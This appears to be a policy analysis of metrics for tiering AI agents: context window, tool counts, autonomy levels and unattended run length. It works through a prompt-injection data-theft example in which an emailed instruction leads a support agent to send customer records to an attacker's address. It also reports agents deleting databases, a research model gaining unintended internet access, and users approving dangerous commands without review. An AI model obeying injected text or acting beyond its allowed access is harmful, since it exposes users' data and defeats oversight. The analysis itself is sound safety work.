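3. After the last portion, the file contains 84 × 250 = 21,000 tokens. The harness loads all of it into one window, with 11,000 tokens to spare.
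4. The model reads the notes together, picks out the places that look suspicious and fetches short pieces of the original code to check them.

An agent like this could probably say what each part of the program does and which parts handle passwords. But it has condensed the code to about 1/96 of its length in tokens, so the details that reveal some flaws will be lost.

For example, a function in portion 12 might insert the name of an uploaded file into a system command without removing dangerous characters, because its programmer assumed that other code had already done so. The code in portion 61 that calls the function doesn't remove them either. An attacker could take over the server by uploading a file with a carefully chosen name. Neither portion looks wrong by itself. If the notes for the two portions are "converts uploaded files" and "accepts uploads from users", the model can read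 both in step 4 and still have no reason to connect them.

The agent could record every assumption that one piece of code makes about another, but it would soon use up its 250 tokens. METR, which evaluates AI models, described this dilemma in its 2024 guidelines for testing them. A summary that is too terse omits important information, and one that is too long makes the agent run out of context. METR advised testers to give models a way to manage long tasks within the context window, since a test without one could underestimate what an agent can do.

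A small context window makes it slower, more expensive and less reliable to find flaws that span distant parts of the code, but it doesn't prevent it. The harness can cut the code into 167 portions of up to 12,000 tokens, so that any two fit in the window together, and have the model read all 13,861 possible pairs. That takes about 333 million tokens, which would cost around $3,300 at the $10 per million input tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra at launch, compared with $20 for reading the code once. The model would then see the whole of every flaw that involves only two portions, though it might still overlook some, and it could miss a flaw spread over three portions entirely. Searching the code for every call to a suspicious function would be far cheaper.

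### What a larger window changes

A larger context window helps even when an agent has good notes. *EdgeBench* compares Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with windows of 200,000 and one million tokens. Both versions could keep files and notes and compact their history. The version with the larger window was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and still 4.4 points ahead after 12 hours.

Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 apparently helped at least as much as making the context window five times larger. Across all 134 of the benchmark's tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 7.1 points higher after two hours and 9.1 points higher after 12, with both models running at the same 256,000-token setting. However, the model and window comparisons use different sets of tasks, and interruptions to the GPT-5.4 service may have widened the 12-hour gap.

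The length of the input can also affect whether an agent follows its safety training. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful and harmless tasks and padded the prompts with varying amounts of other text. Most of the agents became worse at the tasks as the prompts grew, in some cases well before the context window was full. Refusal rates on harmful requests also changed, rising for one model and falling for another. The researchers suspected that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, so a higher rate did not necessarily mean a safer model. The study covers only a few models from 2025, and much of the padding was random text that no real user would send. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model that behaves well on a short prompt will also do so on a very long one.

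### What window size can tell a regulator

Context length may be most useful for deciding how to test a model. If a model accepts a million tokens, safety tests that stop at a few thousand leave most of its range unexamined. A regulator could ask for results at several lengths up to the maximum, on tasks that involve reasoning as well as search. Those results would show how much of the advertised context the model can use.

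Window size is a poor basis for tiers. It limits what a model can consider in one step, which matters for problems like the file-name flaw, where the model has to consider distant details together. But it doesn't limit how much material an agent can get through over a whole task, or indicate what the agent can do with that material. It also isn't a fixed property of the model, since the EdgeBench team ran Opus 4.8 at two window sizes by changing a setting.

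A regulator who wants to know how much information an agent handles would learn more from the total number of tokens it reads during a job. In the codebase example, that total is at least 2 million, whatever the window size. But the total depends on the job as much as on the agent, and nobody knows it for certain until the job is done.

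## The number of tools as a measure of capability

Tools are more closely connected to harm than context length is, because an agent acts through them. Each new tool seems to add to what the agent can do, and a developer can count the tools before anyone runs the agent. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act mentions tool access but gives no number, while the illustrative four-tier scheme sets limits of 3, 10 and 50 tools. To apply limits like these, a regulator would have to decide what counts as one tool, and that decision could move the same agent by two tiers.

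### What counts as one tool

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. A company that wants agents to use its service publishes an MCP server, a program that offers one or more functions. Suppose a project-management company's server offers forty functions, such as creating a task, assigning it and changing its deadline. The user installs the server once and might well count it as one tool, but the model receives forty functions and can call each of them separately. Under the illustrative scheme, the agent can stay in tier 1 if the server counts as one tool but goes into tier 3 if it counts as forty.

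Counting functions is more consistent, but it quickly produces large numbers. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public tools from 19,388 MCP servers, or about nine per server. At that average, an office assistant connected to six services (email, calendar, files, chat, expenses and customer records) would have about 55 tools, which would put it in tier 4 with agents that can change their own parameters.

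The count also depends on when someone takes it. Carey notes in *Code Mode* that Claude Code can search a collection of tools and load only those that look relevant, so an agent might have 200 tools available and five in its prompt. The larger figure is the better measure, because the agent can look up the other 195 when it needs them. Even that figure can change after release. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, 20 of which support MCP. Users of those 20 can generally add tools by connecting more servers, and some agents can write new tools for themselves.

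Developers can also put more into each tool. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (Peilivanidis, 2026) presents Skillware, which packages tested code, instructions and reference data as a single capability that the model can call. An agent might do with one call to such a package what another agent does with a dozen smaller functions.

### One tool that does the work of hundreds

A command line, which runs typed commands on a computer, is a single tool, but an agent can use it to read and delete files, install programs, and download and upload data. A code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, is similarly flexible. What the agent can do with either one depends on the computer's installed programs, network access and stored passwords.

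For example, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare lets customers manage its services through more than 2,500 endpoints. Each endpoint is an address that accepts a particular kind of request, such as listing a website's security rules or changing one. Carey calculates that an MCP server with a separate tool for each endpoint would take up 1.17 million tokens, more than a million-token context window can hold. Cloudflare instead built a server with two tools (InfoQ, 2026), whose descriptions need only about 1,000 tokens.

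The two tools are called search() and execute(). Carey describes an agent whose user asks it to protect a website from a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods the site with traffic. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It writes a short program and passes it to search(), which runs the program on the catalogue of endpoints and returns the ten that deal with the relevant security rules.
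2. It searches again for the details of one endpoint, to find out which types of protection exist.
3. It passes another program to execute(), which asks Cloudflare for the rules already in place on the site.
4. It calls execute() once more to fetch the settings of two sets of rules, and it could change them in the same way.

An agent can use the same two tools to find and operate each new product Cloudflare launches, so it can do more while its tool count stays at two. Cloudflare's current documentation lists a third tool, docs(), which searches the company's manuals. Adding it raised the count from two to three but gave the agent little more than a way to look things up. Cloudflare merged its tools to save context, but a developer could do the same to stay under a legal limit on the number of tools.

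Web browsers have the same effect on the count. All five browser agents in the AI Agent Index act by clicking, typing and navigating, which is enough for nearly anything a person does on a website. Interconnects' *The AI agent spectrum*, an early ranking of agents from simple to complex, equates the complexity of an agent's actions with its "number of integrations". Yet it ranks an agent with general access to a screen, keyboard or command line well above a chatbot with several plugins, even though the chatbot may have more integrations.

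### Counting capabilities instead

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* sets out Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which would attach controls to capabilities instead of tools. The framework's developers, at the government technology agency GovTech and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, point out that many products do the same job. An agent with four web-search tools can do roughly what it could do with one. A single connector to GitHub, where programmers store and share code, lets an agent read proposed changes, submit its own code and more. The developers argue that separate controls for every tool would be too detailed and would soon be obsolete.

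The framework lists 13 capabilities, including code execution, business transactions and internet search, and links each to particular risks. The organisation scores every risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, sets a minimum for both, and must put controls in place for the risks that reach it.

Two invented agents show how this works. Researcher plans a search, looks things up on the web and writes a report. It has three capabilities and 38 applicable risks, of which 10 reach the company's minimum. Vibe Coder builds simple web apps for people who can't program. It has seven capabilities, including code execution and file management, and 48 applicable risks, of which 25 need controls. The difference between 10 and 25 may partly reflect the lower minimum for likelihood that Vibe Coder's company set (3 instead of 4). The total number of applicable risks hardly separates the two agents.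 The developers say that Vibe Coder has twice as many risks from capabilities as Researcher. Since the totals differ by ten, that implies 20 and 10, with the other 28 risks common to both.

This is a better unit than the tool, but the framework also treats systems with more capabilities as "inherently riskier", which brings back some of the problems of counting. An agent whose main capability is business transactions could empty a bank account. One that makes plans, holds conversations and interprets images has more capabilities but may be unable to act on any outside system. The scores for impact and likelihood partly correct for this, but they depend on someone knowing what each capability involves, which is hard to know for code execution. An agent that can run code and reach the internet can search, transfer files and send messages, even if its developer didn't list those capabilities.

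### What a count leaves out

Even with an agreed definition of a tool, the count would treat the two tools in each row of this table as equal.

| What differs | Less dangerous tool | More dangerous tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing | Looks up a customer's order | Changes the order |
| Reversibility | Moves a file to the recycle bin | Sends a cryptocurrency payment |
| Reach | Edits one spreadsheet | Controls a web browser |
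| Credentials | Code-hosting connector with a key to one public project | The same connector with an administrator's key |

Stein gives examples of why the top two rows matter. Agents in live use have deleted databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and they could do so because they had tools for irreversible actions. An agent that can only read and analyse may still mislead its user, but it needs someone to act on what it says.

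Credentials are easy to overlook because they don't appear in a list of tools. A user who connects an agent to Cloudflare's server chooses which permissions to grant, and the server limits the agent to those. Of two agents with the same tools, one might only be able to view settings, while the other can change every security rule on a company's websites.

An agent's actual reach can also differ from its declared reach. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model that was supposed to work offline gained limited internet access, IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

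### Dangerous combinations of access

Some tools are much more dangerous together than apart. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to text the attacker could have written, and has a way to send information out. This is possible because a model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of tokens, and can't reliably tell which instructions to obey. Willison named attacks that exploit this weakness "prompt injection".

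Suppose a customer-support agent has three tools, which let it read incoming emails, look up customer records and open web addresses. An attacker emails it to say that fixing a fault requires looking up the last hundred customers and opening a certain address with their details added to the end. The harness puts the email into the model's prompt. If the model follows the instructions, the attacker's server receives the details as part of the web request, even though the agent has permission to make every call involved.

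Removing any one of the three tools prevents this theft:

- Without the emails, the attacker has no way to give the agent instructions, although it could still leak data by mistake.
- Without the customer records, the agent has nothing worth stealing.
- Without web access, the records stay inside the company, although the attacker might still get the agent to give its user false information.

The number of tools doesn't indicate whether an agent has all three kinds of access. The support agent has them with three tools, while an agent with thirty tools that all read internal files has only one. The danger also doesn't grow steadily with the number of tools, because it can jump when a user adds the tool that provides the last missing kind of access, which could be the third tool or the thirtieth.

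One connector may be enough to leak private data. GitHub's MCP server could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and it could publish proposed changes containing what it had read. Willison describes this as all three patterns "in a single tool", counting the server as one tool although it offers many functions.

An agent's ability to send data out can be hard to spot. Willison points out that stolen data can leave when the agent loads an image from a web address, or through a link that the user clicks. An agent with no tool called "send" may therefore still combine private data, an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Email access alone can supply the first two.

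Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such flaws between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. These fixes don't protect users who combine tools from different suppliers, since no supplier controls the whole set. Some companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent twenty emails would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The problem was still current in 2026, and by September Willison had collected 30 posts about the combination.

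The three-part test covers only data theft. If the support agent could delete customer records, an attacker could email it instructions to do so, and no data would need to leave the company.

### What surveys of agents' tools have found

Stein's survey of tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 shows how much a simple count of tools can differ from what people install. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools by whether they read information, analyse it or change something outside the model using them. It separately marked the servers that give general-purpose access, such as control of a browser or the ability to run any code. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the servers.

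| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads information | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses information | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Acts on something outside the model | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose (overlaps with the other rows) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Half of the published tools only read data, but tools that take actions account for nearly two-thirds of downloads. General-purpose tools make up about one in seven published tools and almost half of downloads. The share of action tools in monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period, mainly because of tools for operating browsers and computers. Most tools support software work and other tasks of medium consequence. Payment tools are an exception, and the number of servers that can execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

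These figures are rough. Stein counts each download as one use of every tool on the server, though an installed tool may never be called. The data omit private tools and many remotely hosted ones. Human experts agreed with the model's general-purpose labels only 72% of the time, so the 45.4% could be off by a fair amount. The gap between publication and use is probably too large to come from labelling errors alone.

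The AI Agent Index describes the kinds of action available to finished agents. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, as of the end of 2025. They included only agents that had write access to a computer and could make at least three tool calls on their own, so the Index can't show how common read-only agents are. Eight of the 13 enterprise agents, which automate business tasks, work through connectors to customer databases. Four of the 30 agents edit files and run terminal commands.

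Enterprise agents tend to have more restricted actions, although 12 of the 13 support MCP, according to the AI Agent Index website, and can therefore use many tools. HubSpot's agents, for example, mostly work with a company's internal databases and tools, which limits the harm they could do outside the company. Ranking agents by tool count could easily place such an agent above a browser agent that can reach the whole web.

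Staufer and colleagues also looked for limits on what the tools can do. They found restrictions on tool permissions for eight of the 30 agents and documentation of a sandbox or similar isolation for nine. They relied on public information and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so some of the others may have undocumented protections, which a regulator relying on published documents would also miss.

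### Do more tools still mean more risk?

A defender of the tool count could accept all this and still argue that, other things being equal, an agent with more tools has more ways to make a mistake and gives attackers more ways to compromise it.

There is some evidence that a long list of mostly irrelevant tools leads agents to make more mistakes. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen and can also call tools. Having tools made most models more accurate. But without the step that picks out relevant tools for each task, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 24.9% to 18.0%. Shuffling the order of the tools made almost no difference. This drop was measured in one 2025 model, and a harness that filtered the list avoided it. A lower score means only that the agent failed at more tasks, and many failures harm nobody.

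Errors also depend on how developers build the tools. Peilivanidis tested 23 models with Skillware, whose tools check every input against a fixed format, and reports that the tools eliminated parameter errors (wrong or badly formed inputs). This is a developer's benchmark of its own product, and checking the format doesn't stop a model from choosing the wrong tool or paying the wrong person. Still, the result suggests that ten carefully built tools could cause fewer errors than three carelessly built ones.

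The argument about attacks is stronger, because each tool may contain a flaw, come from a dishonest supplier or bring in text that an attacker wrote. If every tool had an independent 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw would be about 10% for an agent with 10 tools and 39% for an agent with 50. But this calculation only works if the tools are alike. Carey warns that a command line gives attackers a much broader target than Cloudflare's sandbox, which has no file system and by default can't fetch anything from outside. One command line could be a bigger security problem than dozens of functions that each look up a single fact.

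If two agents have the same kinds of tools, permissions and safeguards, the one with 50 tools is probably riskier than the one with 10. A company could reasonably use a rising count as a prompt to check whether its agent still needs everything connected to it. But a regulator comparing agents from different companies can't assume that they are so similar.

Counting an agent's tools requires listing them, so a regulator who can demand the number can also demand the list, along with what each tool can change and whose credentials it uses. For narrow tools, this would provide most of the information missing from the count. Stein notes that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, while a browser can download either a necessary file or malware. For general-purpose tools, which make up a growing share of downloads, the regulator would have to examine the accounts, computers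 and networks that the agent can reach through them.

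## Autonomy measured by human supervision

A list of an agent's tools and credentials shows what it can reach, but not whether anyone checks its actions before they take effect. A payment tool is less worrying if a person reviews each payment first. An autonomy level measures how far an agent acts without human direction or approval, and a regulator could put agents with higher levels in higher tiers. But the level depends partly on users, who can change how closely they supervise an agent and can approve its actions without reading them.

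### One request at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington, names five levels after the user's role and illustrates each with the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent has the same model, computer and tools at every level, including a web browser and code execution.

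- Level 1, the user as operator: the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers to complete lines of code. It does nothing that the user hasn't requested or approved.
- Level 2, the user as collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
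- Level 3, the user as consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work, but asks which areas to explore and whether its references are reliable. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
- Level 4, the user as approver: the agent displays its plan without waiting for comments. It contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or is about to do something that requires approval.
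- Level 5, the user as observer: the agent produces the whole report alone. The user can read its activity log and switch it off, but can't influence it in any other way.

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because agents at both levels contact the user partway through the job. Before writing up its findings, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent might choose a bullet-pointed format and ask the user to approve or reject it.

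Staufer and colleagues used these levels to classify the agents in the AI Agent Index, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, also uses them. Practitioners may find the levels harder to apply. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tried them in the pilot of a survey of software developers. Participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

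### Choosing a level and certifying it

The five versions of the research agent differ only in the user's role, so Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability.

They use this distinction to criticise company safety frameworks that treat the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously as a danger sign. Suppose a level 5 agent can earn money on its own, while a level 4 agent stops and waits for approval. The first looks more dangerous in a test without a user. But if one click lets the second continue, the two pose similar risks. This is a good objection to such tests, but it also counts against using autonomy levels as risk tiers, since they would put these two agents in different tiers.

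Their own proposal is an autonomy certificate, which would state the highest level at which a particular agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. A developer would obtain one as follows:

1. The developer gives a third party, such as a government institute or a non-profit, a working copy of the agent. With it comes an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher.
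2. The third party runs its own private tests.
3. If the results support the case, the third party issues the certificate, which other developers and their agents can read. Otherwise the developer revises the agent or the case.
4. If the developer later adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment, the certificate needs renewing.

One proposed test of an agent's autonomy level is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches the pass mark, it is rated level 5, the highest. If it fails, a user helps by approving or rejecting its actions, and gives more help in each further round until it passes. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to pass.

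This procedure makes the level depend on capability again. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. An agent that completes 70% of the tasks alone and 85% with a user's approvals is level 4. If a better model raises its solo score to 82%, the agent becomes level 5, even though the developer has not changed when it asks for help. The earlier version could well have been more dangerous to leave unsupervised, because it failed more often.

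### Separate scales for capability and permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil, grades agents on one scale for what they can do (C1 to C5) and another for what the company allows them to do (A1 to A5).

| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns and returns a result | Does one small task each time a person calls it |
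| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise people | Makes recommendations, which people carry out |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that a person has defined | Carries out several steps under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single steps |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitors itself and adapts | Makes and carries out decisions within policies set beforehand |

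Reviewers start with the agent's capability level, which limits its permission level, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people could reverse the agent's actions, who would be accountable, and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they consider lower permission levels, down to A1. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the application.

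One of the company's agents repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. When an engineer requests a repair, a supervising agent sends one sub-agent to locate the gaps, another to read the logs for the cause, and a third to run a job that fills in the missing data. Each sub-agent alone is C3, but the whole system is C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates them. C4 would have permitted A4, but the company chose A3, so a person approves the consequential repairs. An unchecked job could corrupt other systems that use the same data.

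A second agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 reports a year from oil and gas fields. It is C3, but the company allows it only A2, which means it can advise but not act. If an engineer installs the wrong equipment down a well on its advice, nobody can undo the mistake. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often either agent makes errors, so the cases show more about how reviewers reach a decision than about whether the decisions prevented harm.

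A3 covers a wide range of arrangements. A person may approve each action, or the agent may act without approval if its actions are reversible or if other measures limit the damage. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats approval and reversibility separately, because whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* uses "A3" for an agent that takes consequential actions by itself within set limits, which is closer to ExxonMobil's A4, so a law that referred to "A3 agents" would have to specify which scale it meant.

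### Changing the settings

Supervision can change while the agent's model and tools stay the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced such a change for new sessions on individual and team plans. Claude Code previously asked users before running commands or modifying files. In auto mode, a classifier (a separate automated check) instead reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent resumes asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

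Users who had set a different default kept it. Some users had already given the agent more autonomy than auto mode allows. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about command-line actions.

If an autonomy certificate for a product like this were based on the default setting, it would be wrong for many sessions, and a change of default would invalidate it. If it were based on the most permissive setting, almost every configurable programming agent would get a high level, including those whose users check everything. Certifying a company's own installation looks more workable, because an administrator can turn auto mode off for the whole organisation.

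A regulator can't infer the level of supervision from the type of work either. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, including testing, planning and documentation. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The rest came from other sources, such as individual developers varying their approach between activities, or measurement error.

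### Approval without review

A user who leaves every approval prompt switched on may still provide little supervision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would also accept most of them.

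Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, so asking for approval more often seems to make each approval a less reliable safeguard.

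Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so together they would have stopped 943. Anthropic published these results to justify changing its default, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects, but the gap between the testers and auto mode is still very large.

Wu and colleagues found similar habits in a survey of developers, 64% of whom said that they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote were only slightly less likely to often approve some actions without close review (61%, compared with 67% of the others).

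Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). For six of the seven types of action, developers working on safety-critical systems also gave approval without close review more often than other developers. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. But a regulator would most want to rely on developers in these two groups, and there is no sign that they were more careful.

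*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't reveal what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Users may also grant broad permission just to get rid of the prompts. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" for this reason, and only three read prompts carefully.

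People also supervise agents by interrupting them and reviewing their plans. The Decoder reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Plans are easier to compare with what the user wanted, and they come up less often.

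This kind of attention can catch problems that permission prompts miss. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than asked without crossing any permission boundary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex sequences of actions. It recommends human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky and reversible the action is, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable.

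The illustrative four-tier scheme puts an agent in tier 1 only if a human approves every action. If that human behaves like most of Anthropic's testers, the agent is in effect almost unsupervised, and tier 1 is too low for it. Requiring approval only for payments, deletions and a few other serious actions would produce fewer prompts and probably better decisions about each.

### Reading autonomy from code

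A regulator could try to avoid relying on users' habits by inspecting how the developer built the agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tested this with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They graded applications as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

- which actions the system can take
- how isolated its environment is
- whether its agents interact in a fixed, limited or unlimited way
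- how often it consults a human
- how easily people can monitor it.

An agent's code often shows how much human supervision it has. AutoGen, for example, has a human input setting with three values. "Always" makes an agent ask for input after every step, "terminate" makes it consult the user about when to stop, and "never" makes it continue without human input. An inspector can find this setting without running the agent, which saves money and avoids the risk of harm during a test.

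Three researchers graded ten applications. Seven received the highest autonomy grade for human involvement, and eight received it for the actions they could take. The researchers measured the consistency of their grades with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement, which the researchers consider substantial agreement. It was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools and other frameworks, which makes the code harder to assess.

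Inspectors can agree fairly well on whether the code provides for human involvement, but this doesn't measure how much the human controls. An agent set to "always" ask for human input can be configured to continue after a delay if nobody replies. A system can also have one agent that talks to the user while several others work without human input. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and suggest that the answer might depend on which actions require approval. Code inspection also can't reveal whether the user reads the prompts, but it could serve as a simple first check that a developer has built in the controls it advertises.

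### What happened with driving automation

Car makers and regulators have more experience with autonomy levels. SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) summarises the engineering body's J3016 standard, which has six levels, from no automation to full automation. At level 2, the human still does part of the driving, even if the car steers and controls its speed. At level 3, the automated system does all of the driving while it is in use. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels describe features, not whole vehicles, so the same car can have features at different levels.

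SAE called its levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". The current version of the standard (SAE International, 2021) also imposes no requirements, but one of its stated purposes is to help answer questions about the scope of laws and regulations. Lawmakers have used it that way, so a feature's label can determine which rules its maker has to follow.

California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles applied from level 3 upwards and required companies to report how often a human took over. In late 2020, Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its "Full Self-Driving" software, which could steer, brake and turn by itself, was level 2 because Tesla made the driver responsible for supervising it at all times. Tesla therefore didn't have to file those reports when customers used the software on city streets. The department initially accepted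 this classification, but in early 2022 it told the company that it was reconsidering. The developer of an AI agent could similarly add an "approve" button and argue that the agent belongs in a lower tier because a human supervises it.

The US military's advisers had rejected autonomy levels even before SAE published its standard. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed many studies of such levels. In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), its co-chairs called them "counter-productive" for three reasons:

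- They focus on the computer instead of on how it works with its operator.
- They wrongly suggest that machine intelligence comes in separate steps.
- They imply that a vehicle can operate at one level for an entire mission.

A single level can describe only part of a drone's flight. The drone might, for example, take off and land by itself while a person decides what it should watch in between. The task force recommended specifying what the human and the computer each do in each phase of a mission. The same objection applies to an office agent that may search files freely but needs approval for payments. Different writers' levels also rarely agree, as War on the Rocks noted in connection with the Board's decision. The two meanings of "A3" are a recent example.

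The task force was advising on how to design military systems, though, and it wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy. A scale too crude for engineers could still help a court decide who was in charge when something went wrong.

### Levels as a way to assign responsibility

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, takes Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as its model. Under the Act, the person in the car is not criminally liable for how it drives while it is driving itself. The manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. Under a separate law from 2018, insurers compensate victims quickly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

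Interface proposes five levels for AI agents along the same lines, based on how general an agent's functions are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and what tools and environments it can access. Unlike ExxonMobil's scales, these levels combine capability with control. At the lowest levels the user bears most of the liability for harm, and at level 5 the developer bears more of it. Level 5 agents might justify strict liability, which makes a party liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. In the summary, responsibility begins to move towards developers at levels 3 and 4, but the main text groups level 3 with the levels at which users are liable.

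A court could use such a scale to work out what each party should reasonably have done. A user who can see and stop each payment has a duty to check it. If the developer removes that option, the developer has to provide other safeguards. Interface also expects the levels to encourage better controls, because developers could reduce their liability by building agents that ask before they spend money.

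The same incentive could lead developers to add prompts that few people read. The user would then be liable for approving a harmful action, even though 86% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous one. A court could ask whether an ordinary user had a realistic chance of noticing the problem.

Interface also warns of the opposite incentive. If less control always meant less liability, users might choose the most autonomous agent available and expect the developer to pay for any damage. Interface therefore argues that users should remain responsible for choosing an agent carefully and overseeing it. It also acknowledges that cars need official authorisation under the British law but agents have no equivalent, so users can't rely on a regulator having checked an agent first.

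These arguments justify recording who is supposed to supervise an agent and which of its actions that person can stop, but they don't justify lighter requirements for the agent just because it has a supervisor. A developer who wants credit for human supervision could reasonably be required to show that it works, for instance by running an experiment like Anthropic's with typical users and reporting how many dangerous requests they catch.

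## Autonomy measured by the length of unattended work

How much an agent can get wrong before anyone notices depends partly on how much it does between one check and the next. A person who looks in every ten minutes may catch a mistake early, while one who looks in each morning may find a whole night's consequences. The illustrative four-tier scheme therefore limits the longest unattended run, with cut-offs at 1 hour and 24 hours. But the length of a run can mean either clock time or a number of actions, and people often confuse both with the time horizon, which measures something else:

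- Clock time is how many minutes or hours the agent works before a human intervenes.
- The action count is how many actions it takes before a human intervenes.
- The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. It shows how hard a task the model can manage, not how long any agent runs.

### Ten hours of readings and ten minutes of trades

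Suppose one agent reads a temperature sensor every minute for ten hours, and another makes a thousand share trades in ten minutes.

| | Sensor agent | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 10 hours | 10 minutes |
| Action count | 600 | 1,000 |
| Actions that change something outside the agent | 0 | 1,000 |
| Time a person would need for one action | A few seconds | Perhaps a few minutes |

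Clock time puts the sensor agent in tier 3 and the trading agent in tier 2. This is backwards because the sensor agent can't change anything, while the trading agent could lose a lot of money before its owner noticed. Counting actions ranks them correctly, but only by luck. If the sensor agent took a reading every second, its 36,000 readings would rank it above the trading agent again.

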